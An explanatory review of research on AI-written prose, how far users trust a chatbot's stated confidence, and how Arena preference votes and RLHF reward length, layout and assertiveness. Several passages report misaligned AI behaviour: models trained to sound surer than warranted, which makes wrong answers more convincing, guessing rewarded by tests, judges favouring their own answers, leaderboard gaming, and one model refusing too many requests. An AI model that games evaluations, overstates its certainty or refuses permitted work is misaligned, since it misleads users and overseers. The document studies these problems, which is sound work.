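Good English is easier to write for people who grew up speaking it, so polished prose was always partly a sign of where an author came from. A reader who judged chemists' work by its prose would have underrated good chemists from Seoul or São Paulo. Dalaman, Kalay and Kettlewell (2025), in *Bridging Language Barriers*, classified more than a million authors as native or non-native speakers and found that language models had narrowed the gap in vocabulary variety between the two groups. Prose therefore reveals less about an author's background, which helps readers judge the research.

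Kusumegi and colleagues found that output rose most among authors for whom English was probably a barrier. On the biology archive, authors with Asian names at Asian institutions posted 89% more papers after they began using AI, compared with 40% more for authors with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. These figures don't measure the quality of the extra papers.

At *Organization Science*, AI did not visibly help teams based entirely outside English-speaking countries get their papers past editors and on to referees. Their rejection rate at this stage was about 32 percentage points higher than that of other teams, and using AI did not reduce the gap. Among papers that reached referees, heavier AI use was associated with more rejections for the other teams, but not for teams based entirely outside English-speaking countries. Smoother English may not help much if editors were objecting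 to a paper's topic or theory.

### What readers use instead

Readers who learn less from prose may fall back on reputation. Kusumegi and colleagues worry that editors will rely more on an author's pedigree and university, which would undo the gains for outsiders. *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026) similarly argues mathematically that as AI makes job application materials less informative, the best available selection rule comes closer to choosing by visible qualities such as credentials and work history. On Freelancer.com, visible characteristics were so weakly related to estimated ability that even the best available rule would often choose badly.

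There is still little direct evidence of what readers now rely on instead of polished prose. In experiments by Cowgill and colleagues, demand for costlier evidence, such as background checks or market research, was about 6% to 9% higher among judges who knew that applicants could use ChatGPT. Recruiters still value good prose, however. *Labor market signals* (2026) reports that AI improved weaker applicants' letters without winning them more interviews, because it mostly improved standard passages that recruiters gave little weight. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they placed more value on good letters written by people, though this helps recruiters only if they can tell which letters those are.

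Some institutions have started asking people to speak instead of write. *Generative AI & Two Forms of Decoupling* (2026) cites reports from this year of a publication that accepts story pitches only by phone and of colleges turning to oral exams. Institutions could also use AI to evaluate written work, but that may introduce new surface cues. According to the title of *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models, independent of candidate quality* (2026), AI evaluators can prefer an application because of the model that wrote it.

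Most replacements for the cover letter take up the employer's time rather than the applicant's. Five minutes on the phone with each of 63 applicants would take more than five hours, for a job that pays about $108. In an interview with the Tuck School of Business, *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggested live conversations and tests for more valuable jobs. She also suggested hiring someone for the first 10% of the work before offering the rest, which lets an employer judge a sample of the work for about $11.

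## How sure AI chatbots sound and how far users believe them

Someone who asks a chatbot a question may have only the answer to judge by, whereas an employer who receives a cover letter written with AI can still phone or test the applicant. A human adviser who doesn't know enough to answer may hesitate, but a chatbot can write just as fluently when it is wrong as when it is right. Researchers can test whether users take this fluency as evidence of accuracy. Unlike researchers who study human advisers, they can also read a language model's confidence from its internal probabilities and compare it with what users believe.

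### Measuring what users miss

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, used these probabilities as the model's confidence. They gave multiple-choice questions to GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2, two models from 2022 and 2023, and recorded the probability of each answer, A, B, C or D. A 46% probability for C counted as 46% confidence in C. GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions in a few words. The researchers then showed it each question with its own answer, asked whether the answer was true or false, and used the probability of "true" as its confidence.

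Each model also explained its answer. The researchers showed 122 people the questions and explanations, but not the models' probabilities, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right.

To measure calibration, Steyvers and colleagues sorted the answers into bands by confidence and compared each band's average confidence with its actual accuracy:

calibration error = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band) × |average confidence − share right|

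They measured discrimination by the *area under the curve* (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen right answer got a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. The *calibration gap* is how much worse the users' calibration is than the model's, and the *discrimination gap* is the same comparison for discrimination.

| Model | Calibration error: model | Calibration error: users | AUC: model | AUC: users |
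|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.78 | 0.59 |

With the two older models, the calibration gap was about 14 to 16 percentage points, mostly because users overestimated the answers' accuracy. With GPT-4o mini it was only about 2 points, but the discrimination gap was the largest of the three. Its users trusted the answers about the right amount overall but could barely tell which ones were correct.

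The choice of questions may have made users look more overconfident than they would be in daily life. Steyvers and colleagues chose many questions on which the models had low confidence. GPT-4o mini got 85% of a larger sample of trivia questions right but only 63% of those in the experiment. A user who expected 85% would have been right about trivia questions in general but would have seemed overconfident by 22 points. But the choice of questions can't explain the results for PaLM 2, which got 51% of the full set of multiple-choice questions right and 50% of the selected ones.

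The researchers gave the model its answer and asked it to explain that answer, without asking how likely it was to be right. This may have made the explanations sound more confident than the probabilities warranted. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that once a model has produced an answer, the most probable text to follow is text that supports it. Training on people's preferences may also favour assertive answers.

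### Longer explanations

In a second experiment with 179 people, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. The long ones from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version had about nine words, such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]."

People were more confident in answers with short explanations than in answers with none, and most confident when the explanations were long. But the extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. Their average AUC for telling them apart was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and the statistical test gave moderate evidence that there was no real difference.

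An explanation could help a reader who knows enough to check it. One of GPT-3.5's short explanations gave the right answer to a question about colliding carts but wrongly stated that velocity is conserved in collisions. A physicist would notice the mistake, but most of the participants didn't know enough to. When they answered the multiple-choice questions with a model's help, they agreed with its answer 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model's answers to those questions were right 39% of the time.

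Participants who rated their own knowledge of a topic above 50% were not clearly better at spotting GPT-3.5's errors than those who rated it lower. People can misjudge their own knowledge, so this result doesn't show how real experts would do.

### Trust in AI medical answers

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, studied medical answers, where an error could do more harm. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients' questions, and had GPT-3, a model from 2020, answer them too. They used four physicians' ratings to class 56% of the AI answers as high accuracy and 44% as low accuracy. Then 96 members of the public each rated ten answers without knowing who or what had written them.

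| | Doctors' answers | AI, high accuracy | AI, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Understood the answer (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 4.58 | 4.48 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

People trusted the high-accuracy AI answers significantly more than the doctors' answers, and trusted the low-accuracy AI answers about as much as the doctors'. Their willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly.

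A confident tone was probably not the main reason readers trusted the AI answers. When a patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would cure air trapped under the skin, the doctor's reply began with a flat "No", while the AI answer said that surgery might help but was not guaranteed to. The doctors' and AI answers were similar in length and scored similarly on a standard readability formula. But readers said they understood the AI answers better, and some of the doctors' answers contained typing errors and unexplained abbreviations, so clear, tidy prose may have done more than a confident tone to make readers trust the AI answers.

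The title's claim that people "over trust" AI is harder to establish than these ratings suggest. An answer could be placed in the low-accuracy group because most of the physicians said "maybe" when asked if it was accurate, even if none of them called it wrong. The physicians also knew that they were rating AI answers. When six other physicians rated answers without knowing the source, their accuracy ratings did not differ significantly between the doctors' answers and the AI's, so readers who trusted both equally may have been right to do so.

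There is better evidence that readers had trouble telling good AI answers from bad ones. They trusted the high-accuracy answers only 0.2 points more than the low-accuracy ones, a *d* of about 0.2. But they were only imagining being the patient, and someone with a real symptom might read more carefully or already know more about it.

### Answers that never mention doubt

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined how often models expressed certainty or doubt. They put multiple-choice questions to nine GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models between June and November 2023. When asked only the question, the models included a phrase such as "I'm certain" or "I'm not sure" in only 5% of their answers. When also asked to indicate their certainty, they did so in 65%.

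Across all prompts that asked for reasoning or certainty, 20% of answers contained a confident phrase and 14% a doubtful one. The confident answers were right 53% of the time and the doubtful ones 32%, compared with 25% for guessing. These figures imply that confident phrases appeared in about 24% of right answers and 17% of wrong ones, so a confident phrase multiplied the odds that an answer was right by only about 1.4.

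Most answers contained neither a confident nor a doubtful phrase, so Zhou and colleagues also tested how people read a plain statement. They told 25 people about an AI agent called Marvin and showed them the beginnings of its answers to questions about obscure capital cities. The participants decided whether to rely on Marvin or look up the answer later. They relied on it nearly 90% of the time when the answer began with either a confident phrase or a plain statement such as "The answer is...", and about 10% of the time when it began with a doubtful phrase. If other users read plain statements the same way, almost every answer those models gave in 2023 would have sounded certain.

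These models are old, so the figures are weak evidence of how newer ones phrase their answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) reports a related problem: most of the leading models still rarely decline to answer, so they cover more questions but also give many wrong answers. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) warns that overconfidence in models asked to play an "Expert" may lead users to trust wrong answers.

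### "I'm not sure, but..."

The obvious remedy is to add doubt to the answers. *I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 404 people, who each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Three groups saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, based on real responses that Microsoft's Copilot gave in July 2023. The researchers chose the questions so that half of the answers were right. For two of these groups, they added doubt to a random half of the answers, with personal wording for one group ("I'm not sure, but...") and impersonal wording for the other ("It's not clear, but..."). A fourth group had no AI. All four groups could search the internet.

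| | AI without doubt | Personal doubt | Impersonal doubt | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Answered correctly | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Did their own internet search | 19.1% | 27.0% | 23.2% | 92.9% |
| Wanted to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

When the AI expressed personal doubt, people agreed with it less and were more accurate. Impersonal doubt had similar effects, but neither was statistically significant. An exploratory analysis suggested that personal doubt improved accuracy because people accepted fewer of the AI's wrong answers.

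Kim and colleagues placed the doubt at random, so it gave no clue about which answers were wrong. It seems to have helped by making people warier of the system in general. In the personal-doubt group, accuracy was about the same for answers with doubt (75.7%) and without it (73.6%), and well above the 63.9% among people who never saw any doubt. The wariness was justified because the system was wrong half the time. But the people with no AI did at least as well as any other group, and took less time than those who saw the AI's answers without doubt.

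People in the impersonal-doubt group agreed with 70.9% of the doubtful answers and 84.7% of the others, a significant difference. In the personal-doubt group, the figures were 73.4% and 79.5%, and the difference was not significant. Personal doubt may therefore do more to lower trust in the whole system, while impersonal doubt may apply more to the answer it comes with. The experiment did not test this contrast directly.

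Users took the doubt into account but didn't treat it as a reason to discard the answer. They agreed with doubtful answers more than 70% of the time, while people who hadn't seen those answers reached the same ones 58.4% of the time. Marvin's users responded far more to doubt, perhaps because they only had to say that they would look something up, whereas checking a medical question takes effort.

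People were also less keen to use the system when it expressed personal doubt. One participant called it "very non-committal". A company whose chatbot uses phrases like these may therefore lose users to a rival whose chatbot sounds surer, even if the phrases would help its own users get more answers right.

### Doubt in the right places

Besides making users wary, doubt can help them tell right answers from wrong ones if it appears mainly with the wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues tested this in their second experiment by having the models write explanations that were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". People's confidence followed the wording closely. The researchers then simulated a chatbot that matches its wording to its confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two happened to match.

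| Model | Calibration error: usual wording | Calibration error: matched wording | AUC: usual wording | AUC: matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.29 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

Matched wording closed between about a third and two-thirds of the discrimination gap. These figures are somewhat inflated, because the researchers chose the cut-offs between "not sure", "somewhat sure" and "sure" that gave the best results on the same data. But for GPT-3.5, even the average over all the cut-offs they tried (a calibration error of 0.20 and an AUC of 0.65) was better than the result with the usual wording.

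Knowing which answers to doubt did not help people answer the multiple-choice questions, because they had no better answers of their own. Kim and colleagues' participants could search the internet for a better answer when they doubted the one they were given.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether people learn what a chatbot's phrases mean. In a 50-question version of the Marvin game, players gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and got nothing for looking the answer up. They saw the result each time. When confident phrases appeared only with right answers and doubtful ones only with wrong answers, players made the correct choice 97% of the time.

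Another group saw five confident wrong answers among the first 20 questions. They chose correctly on 76% of those questions, almost exactly what they would have scored by relying on every confident answer. Doing so was sensible, because two-thirds of the confident answers were right and a wrong one lost them no more than a right one gained. But when Marvin's phrases became perfectly reliable for the last 30 questions, these players still chose correctly only 86% of the time. Players who had first seen five right answers phrased with doubt recovered to 98%.

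Early overconfidence may therefore lead people to keep discounting a chatbot's confidence after it has become trustworthy. This is not necessarily irrational, since players could not have known that the errors would stop. Each group had only 25 people, and the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring fifth of participants to remove careless ones.

### Words or numbers

A chatbot could also express its uncertainty as a percentage. Kim and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues used words instead, partly because earlier research had found that people often misread numerical uncertainty. Words feel natural but are vague. Zhou and colleagues found that people varied widely in whether they relied on phrases between confidence and doubt.

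Some evidence favours expressing uncertainty in numbers. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Bansal and others in which people were better at classifying the tone of texts and answering questions when they were shown an AI system's numerical confidence. The experiments on forecasts from advisers and statistical models also support this, because people accepted numerical ranges but thought less of advisers who said they were "not sure". None of the three chatbot studies compared words with numbers directly, so the best format for chatbot users is still unknown.

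How reliable a confidence number is also depends on how it is produced. Steyvers and colleagues cite research in which asking a model to state its confidence worked less well than reading its internal probabilities. Even a well-calibrated number can be useless, like a forecast that gives the same chance of rain every morning. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* argues that earlier work showed mainly that models can be well calibrated, and that for many confidence scores, calibration is only weakly related to discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones.

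### How much doubt is worth having

The same paper puts the ceiling for discrimination in published results at an AUC of about 0.85. What this means for users depends on how many errors a chatbot is supposed to flag. If confidence in right and wrong answers follows two bell curves of equal width, then to catch a share *c* of the wrong answers, a chatbot must also flag this share of the right ones:

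right answers flagged = Φ(Φ⁻¹(*c*) − √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUC))

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ, the share of a standard bell curve below a given value.

| AUC | Right answers flagged to catch half the errors | Right answers flagged to catch 90% of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.59 (users reading the usual explanations) | 37% | 83% |
| 0.75 (GPT-3.5's internal confidence) | 17% | 63% |
| 0.85 (the ceiling in published results) | 7% | 43% |

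A chatbot that tried to flag nearly every error would therefore have to express doubt about a large share of its right answers, even at the ceiling. If it flagged every answer, the doubt would carry no information about any particular one. A permanent notice that the chatbot can make mistakes has this problem and, like the random doubt in Kim and colleagues' experiment, can at best correct a user's general level of trust.

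Whether that level needs correcting depends on how accurate the chatbot is and what else the user could do. Suppose a chatbot is right 90% of the time and a user who searches the internet himself is right 74% of the time, like the group without AI. At an AUC of 0.85, flagging half the errors means flagging about 11% of all answers. If the user searches only when an answer is flagged, his accuracy rises from 90% to about 92%. If the same number of flags are placed at random, it falls to about 88%, because he replaces answers that are right 90% of the time with ones that are right 74% of the time.

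If the chatbot is right 95% of the time, even well-placed flags barely help him. About 73% of the flagged answers are now right, so he does no better by searching, and may well do worse if questions that are hard for the chatbot are also hard to look up. A user like him can reasonably believe the chatbot every time, whatever its tone. The same flag is more useful to a patient who can ask a doctor, because she has a better alternative than an internet search and more to lose from the remaining errors.

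## How length, layout and assertiveness win votes for AI answers

AI companies ask people which of two answers they prefer, then train later models to write more like the preferred ones. Researchers call records of these choices *preference data*. If people choose answers because they are long or sound sure, the next model may learn to write longer or surer answers, whether or not those answers are correct.

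### A leaderboard built on blind votes

The best-known preference data come from Chatbot Arena (later LMArena, now Arena), a website that university researchers opened in spring 2023. A visitor types a question and sees answers from two unnamed models side by side. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), the visitor can vote for either answer, call it a tie or say that both are bad. The site names the models only after the vote, so their reputations can't influence it.

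Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Chatbot Arena*, explain how the site turns votes into a ranking. It uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor a single number for its strength. If *a* and *b* are the strengths of models A and B, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

Two equally strong models each win half the time. A lead of 0.2 in strength means winning 55% of the time, and a lead of 1 means 73%. A computer finds the strengths that best fit all the votes. The leaderboard shows these strengths on a scale borrowed from chess, where a lead of 400 points means ten-to-one odds in favor of the stronger model.

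To check the votes, Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students at Berkeley to judge some of the same pairs of answers. The students didn't know which models had written the answers, and spent three to five minutes on each pair looking up facts. In comparisons between GPT-4 Turbo and the much weaker Llama 2 13B, the voters agreed with the two students 73% and 78% of the time, while the students agreed with each other 90% of the time. Voters preferred GPT-4 Turbo in 81% of these comparisons, while the students preferred it in 89% and 87%. Chiang and colleagues attribute the gap mostly to voters making mistakes or overlooking factual errors. But when GPT-4 Turbo faced GPT-3.5 Turbo, voters agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other. Votes are therefore informative about quality, but voters miss some errors that a few minutes of checking would reveal.

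### Estimating the weight of style

In 2024, many users wondered why GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, ranked so high on the leaderboard and Anthropic's Claude models so low. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024), by the group then running the site, tested whether style was the reason. It added four terms to the formula:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* − *b* + *g*₁ × length + *g*₂ × lists + *g*₃ × headings + *g*₄ × bold))

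Each term compares the two answers in proportion to their total. For length, this is

(length of A − length of B) ÷ (length of A + length of B)

By this measure, answers of 40 and 20 tokens (words or pieces of words) differ in length by 0.33, while answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by only 0.02. LMSYS then rescaled the four differences so that one unit is a typical difference for each. It estimated the cue weights, *g*₁ to *g*₄, and the models' strengths together from the votes. This adjustment is called *style control*.

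| Terms in the formula | Length | Lists | Headings | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Layout only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length mattered far more than layout. Lists seem more than three times as important when the formula leaves out length, probably because longer answers tend to contain more lists.

In an invented example, model A gives slightly better answers than model B and would win 55% of the time if their styles were the same, which is a lead of 0.201 in log-odds. But B's answers are one unit longer and have one unit more of each kind of layout. B gains 0.249 from length and 0.031 + 0.024 + 0.019 from layout, a total of 0.323. This puts A behind by 0.122, so it wins 47% of the time. B would therefore rank first on the ordinary leaderboard but second with style control.

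B's style adds about 56 points on the chess scale. For comparison, the Grok-3 preview ranked first in an early-2025 copy of the leaderboard on Hugging Face, with a score of 1,404 and a margin of error of about 6 points. It ranked third with style control.

### Which models moved

The table shows how the overall ranks of six models in LMSYS's 2024 analysis changed with each adjustment.

| Model | No adjustment | Length only | Layout only | Both |
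|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The two small models fell and the two Claude models rose. The changes were similar for hard prompts, where GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th and Claude 3 Opus rose from 14th to 7th. LMSYS also says Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but its figures show no change overall and a rise of one place on hard prompts.

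These ranks make some changes look bigger than they are. A model's rank is one plus the number of models that are clearly better, so models with overlapping margins of error can tie. Five models tied for sixth place before the adjustment, so a small change in score could separate them by several places.

Style was probably not the only reason GPT-4o mini ranked so high. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* reviews the model's battles with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and describes its distinctive lists and line breaks, but also reports that Claude refused slightly too many requests. A refusal is a failure to help, which style control is not meant to adjust for.

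Style control can also overcorrect for length. It estimates the effect of length partly from battles between the same two models, by checking whether a model wins more often when its answer is unusually long. But as LMSYS points out, a model that works through a problem step by step may write an answer that is both longer and better, and style control would then attribute part of the improvement to length. LMSYS said it hoped to run randomised trials, which could avoid this problem by changing an answer's length while keeping its content the same.

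In other cases, style control removes too little of style's effect, because it adjusts only for the features it counts. Arena's *Sentiment Control* also adjusted for emoji and tone, which a language model classified from very negative to very positive. Answers with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Claude 3.7 rose in the ranking after this adjustment, while Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick fell.

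### Llama 4 Maverick

That experimental version caused a dispute in April 2025. Meta had just released Llama 4 Maverick, but the leaderboard listed Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, which was not the version people could download from Hugging Face.

After users raised questions, LMArena said that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025). It added that Meta's interpretation of the site's policy "did not match what we expect from model providers". LMArena released more than 2,000 of the battles for public review, promised to add the downloadable version and changed its rules.

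Under the changed rules, companies can still use votes to decide what to release. Arena's April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, requires a company that openly previews a model on the site to confirm in writing that it will release the same model. But companies may test several unreleased versions anonymously, and Arena gives them conversation data from these tests to help them improve their models.

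A company that tests several versions and publishes only the best score can benefit from luck. If five equally good versions each get 1,000 votes, the best score will be about 10 points too high on average, judging by Grok-3's margin of error. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised such private testing and selective reporting. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed some of the paper's figures, including open models' share of the leaderboard, which the paper put at 8.8% and LMArena at 40.9%.

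Arena now marks a score as preliminary until it has collected enough new votes after the model's release. New votes correct for luck in the earlier votes, but they don't help if the company chose the version with the most appealing manner, because new voters will probably like that manner too.

### Raters miss more errors in assertive answers

None of the four features in style control measures how sure an answer sounds. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) varied this by giving language models hidden instructions. One was to respond in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", and another was to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". The models summarised news articles, described products and answered how-to questions. Paid raters checked the answers for several kinds of error, and Hosking and colleagues carefully checked a smaller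 sample themselves. The table leaves out answers in which the model refused the request.

| Instruction | Raters found a factual error | Hosking and colleagues found one |
|---|---|---|
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The raters reported about 57% as many errors as Hosking and colleagues did in the cautious answers, but only 9% as many in the assertive ones. They apparently trusted assertive answers more, as users in other experiments did with confident chatbot replies. Asking for complex or simple language did not significantly change how many factual errors the raters reported.

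The figures in the last column are rough because they come from only about 60 answers per instruction, and Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that they were not strictly unbiased checkers. The evidence that the raters were biased is stronger. They reported only a third as many errors in the assertive answers as in the cautious ones, and there is no sign that the assertive answers were more accurate. Tone may not explain all of the difference, because the cautious answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer factual claims, so the raters had less to check.

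The raters' instructions told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. But they earned £0.60 for checking two answers, each for seven kinds of error. At the typical pay of just over £13 an hour, that works out to less than three minutes, so they could save a lot of effort by not checking an answer that sounded right.

Other raters scored the answers for overall quality, and their scores correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. This doesn't show whether assertiveness raised the scores or better answers seemed more assertive. In a related experiment, Hosking and colleagues estimated how much each kind of error lowered the overall score. Refusing a reasonable request lowered it most, and factual errors lowered it much less. Errors were more closely related to the scores when raters had to check for them before scoring, so asking for the check first may be a simple way to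 make preference data more accurate.

### From votes to training

The usual way of training on preference data is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). It has three steps.

1. People compare two answers to the same question and choose the one they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, and training adjusts it until preferred answers tend to score higher than rejected ones. The formula is usually Bradley–Terry again, with scores for answers in place of strengths for models.
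3. The chatbot writes new answers and the reward model scores them. An algorithm, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), changes the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

If voters favour assertive answers, a reward model trained on their votes can learn to score assertiveness highly. A chatbot trained to raise that score can then do so by sounding surer, which may be easier than becoming more accurate.

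Training can also turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Developers usually penalise the chatbot for moving too far from the way it wrote before. In theory, the best it can do under this penalty is to change how often it gives one answer rather than another by

new odds = old odds × e^(score difference ÷ *β*)

where a larger *β* means a stronger penalty. Suppose a chatbot is equally likely to write an assertive answer or a cautious one, both equally accurate, and 56% of voters prefer the assertive one. A reward model that matches the voters will score it about 0.25 higher. If *β* is 1, the trained chatbot will write the assertive answer 56% of the time, just as often as voters prefer it. If *β* is 0.1, it will do so 92% of the time. Real training is messier than this, but the example shows that voters don't need to have a strong bias for the chatbot to end up with one.

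*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) found that the reward models it tested gave higher scores to answers that stated high confidence, regardless of how good the answers were, and that RLHF tends to make models overstate how confident they are. Hosking and colleagues found preliminary evidence of a similar effect. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got the same quality ratings. But the models came from different companies and differed in other ways, so RLHF may not be the reason. RLHF can also make a model's wrong answers more convincing to people.

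*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* proposes two remedies. One includes stated confidence in the reward model's training, so that the reward model learns to match confidence to quality. The other adjusts each reward by comparing it with a running average of earlier rewards, a rough measure of whether an answer is better or worse than usual. Both improved the models' calibration while keeping performance about the same as with ordinary PPO. Neither can make confidence fully reliable if the reward model gives wrong answers high scores.

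### Tests that reward guessing

Votes are only one reason models sound surer than they should. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that models would produce some falsehoods even if their training texts contained no errors. It reports that when three popular chatbots were asked for the title of a dissertation by Adam Kalai, one of its authors, none gave the correct title or year.

The paper also blames how developers grade models. Many tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing can raise a model's score but can't lower it.

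In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, two models both know the answers to 60. One says "I don't know" to the other 40 and scores 60. The other guesses, gets 10 of the 40 right and scores 70, but also gives 30 wrong answers. A developer who chooses by score will choose the model that never says "I don't know".

Taking away points for wrong answers changes this. If the test takes away *k* points for each wrong answer, a model with a chance *p* of being right gains from answering only if

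*p* > *k* / (1 + *k*)

With a penalty of one point, a model should answer only if it is more than 50% sure. The guessing model would then score 40 and the other would still score 60. With a penalty of three points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure. Users could then learn something from a model's decision to answer, provided the model can tell how likely it is to be right.

### AI models as judges

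Human votes are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often have one language model judge the answers of others. In the study by Chiang and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with the graduate students 76% to 81% of the time, about as often as the voters did.

AI judges have similar weaknesses to human ones. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had people and language models compare deliberately flawed, machine-generated answers. The judges rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. *Style Outweighs Substance* found that AI judges' preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of a model's quality. If AI judges and human voters both prefer the same surface features, their agreement is weaker evidence of which answers are better.

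AI judges also tend to prefer their own answers. In September 2026, Arena reported that models choose their own answers 70% more often than people choose them. If people chose a model's answer in 40 of 100 comparisons, the model itself would choose it in 68. This difference is hard to explain by the quality of the answers, unless AI judges notice merits that human voters miss. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* that a strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, and that most earlier studies could not test this because they used subjective tasks.

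AI judges' preference for their own answers seems to depend partly on style. Mahbub and Feng, in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, reduced it by replacing a few words in an answer with synonyms, which made the author harder to recognise. Paraphrasing the whole answer could reverse the improvement, so changing the style more thoroughly does not necessarily make the judge fairer.

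### Is clear layout a merit?

Numbered steps help someone follow a recipe, and a longer explanation may answer the reader's next question. Layout and length therefore seem to be part of an answer's quality. LMSYS says that people care about an answer's style as well as its content, and that it makes sense for style to affect their votes.

The right adjustment for style therefore depends on what the ranking is for. Someone choosing a chatbot for everyday use may want the unadjusted ranking, because they will be reading its answers. Someone who needs correct answers to medical questions has more reason to worry about the effect of style, because a well-formatted answer can still give the wrong dose. Layout has almost no value to a developer who will reformat the answers. It is also poor evidence of a model's ability, because a weak model can produce headings and bullet points as easily as a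 strong one.

Tone can be part of what the user asked for. Arena found that very negative answers beat neutral ones 54% of the time, probably because some visitors had asked the chatbot to mock them. Adjusting for tone would take credit away from a model for doing what the user wanted.

Giving extra credit for assertiveness is harder to defend. When a model always sounds assertive, readers can't use its tone to judge which answers to trust and, judging by Hosking and colleagues' results, are less likely to notice its errors. Hosking and colleagues also found that some models sounded less assertive but got equally good quality ratings, so developers may be able to reduce assertiveness without lowering those ratings.

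### What Arena corrects for now

Style control has become standard for Arena's text rankings. LLM Reference's *Chatbot Arena*, an independent tracker, lists it as the default view in October 2026. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which describes a rival leaderboard, also has a section on style control.

The same correction doesn't work everywhere. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 the site went back to the ordinary formula for chatbots that search the web, after noticing that style affected votes on them differently. In May 2026 it began counting votes from ordinary chats that it had turned into battles between two models. Voters in these battles tended to favour the answer on the left, so Arena added another term to the formula to correct for position. It could do this without removing any real merit because an answer's position is unrelated to its quality.

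In July 2026, Arena introduced a ranking that also takes accuracy into account. Arena had labelled more than 2 million claims in the models' answers for this purpose, and by default it gives factual accuracy a weight of 25% and people's preferences the remaining 75%. Suppose model A wins 55% of the votes against model B but only 30% of the comparisons for accuracy. If Arena simply mixes the two kinds of result, A's overall share is

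0.75 × 55% + 0.25 × 30% ≈ 49%

so B comes out slightly ahead. If A won 60% of the votes, it would stay ahead despite being less accurate.

Adjusting rankings for accuracy avoids having to decide which features of an answer are mere style. It can also count errors that voters missed because an answer sounded sure. But it works only for claims that someone can check against credible sources online. The adjustment was also off by default when it was introduced, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards*, so visitors had to select it from a menu of filters.
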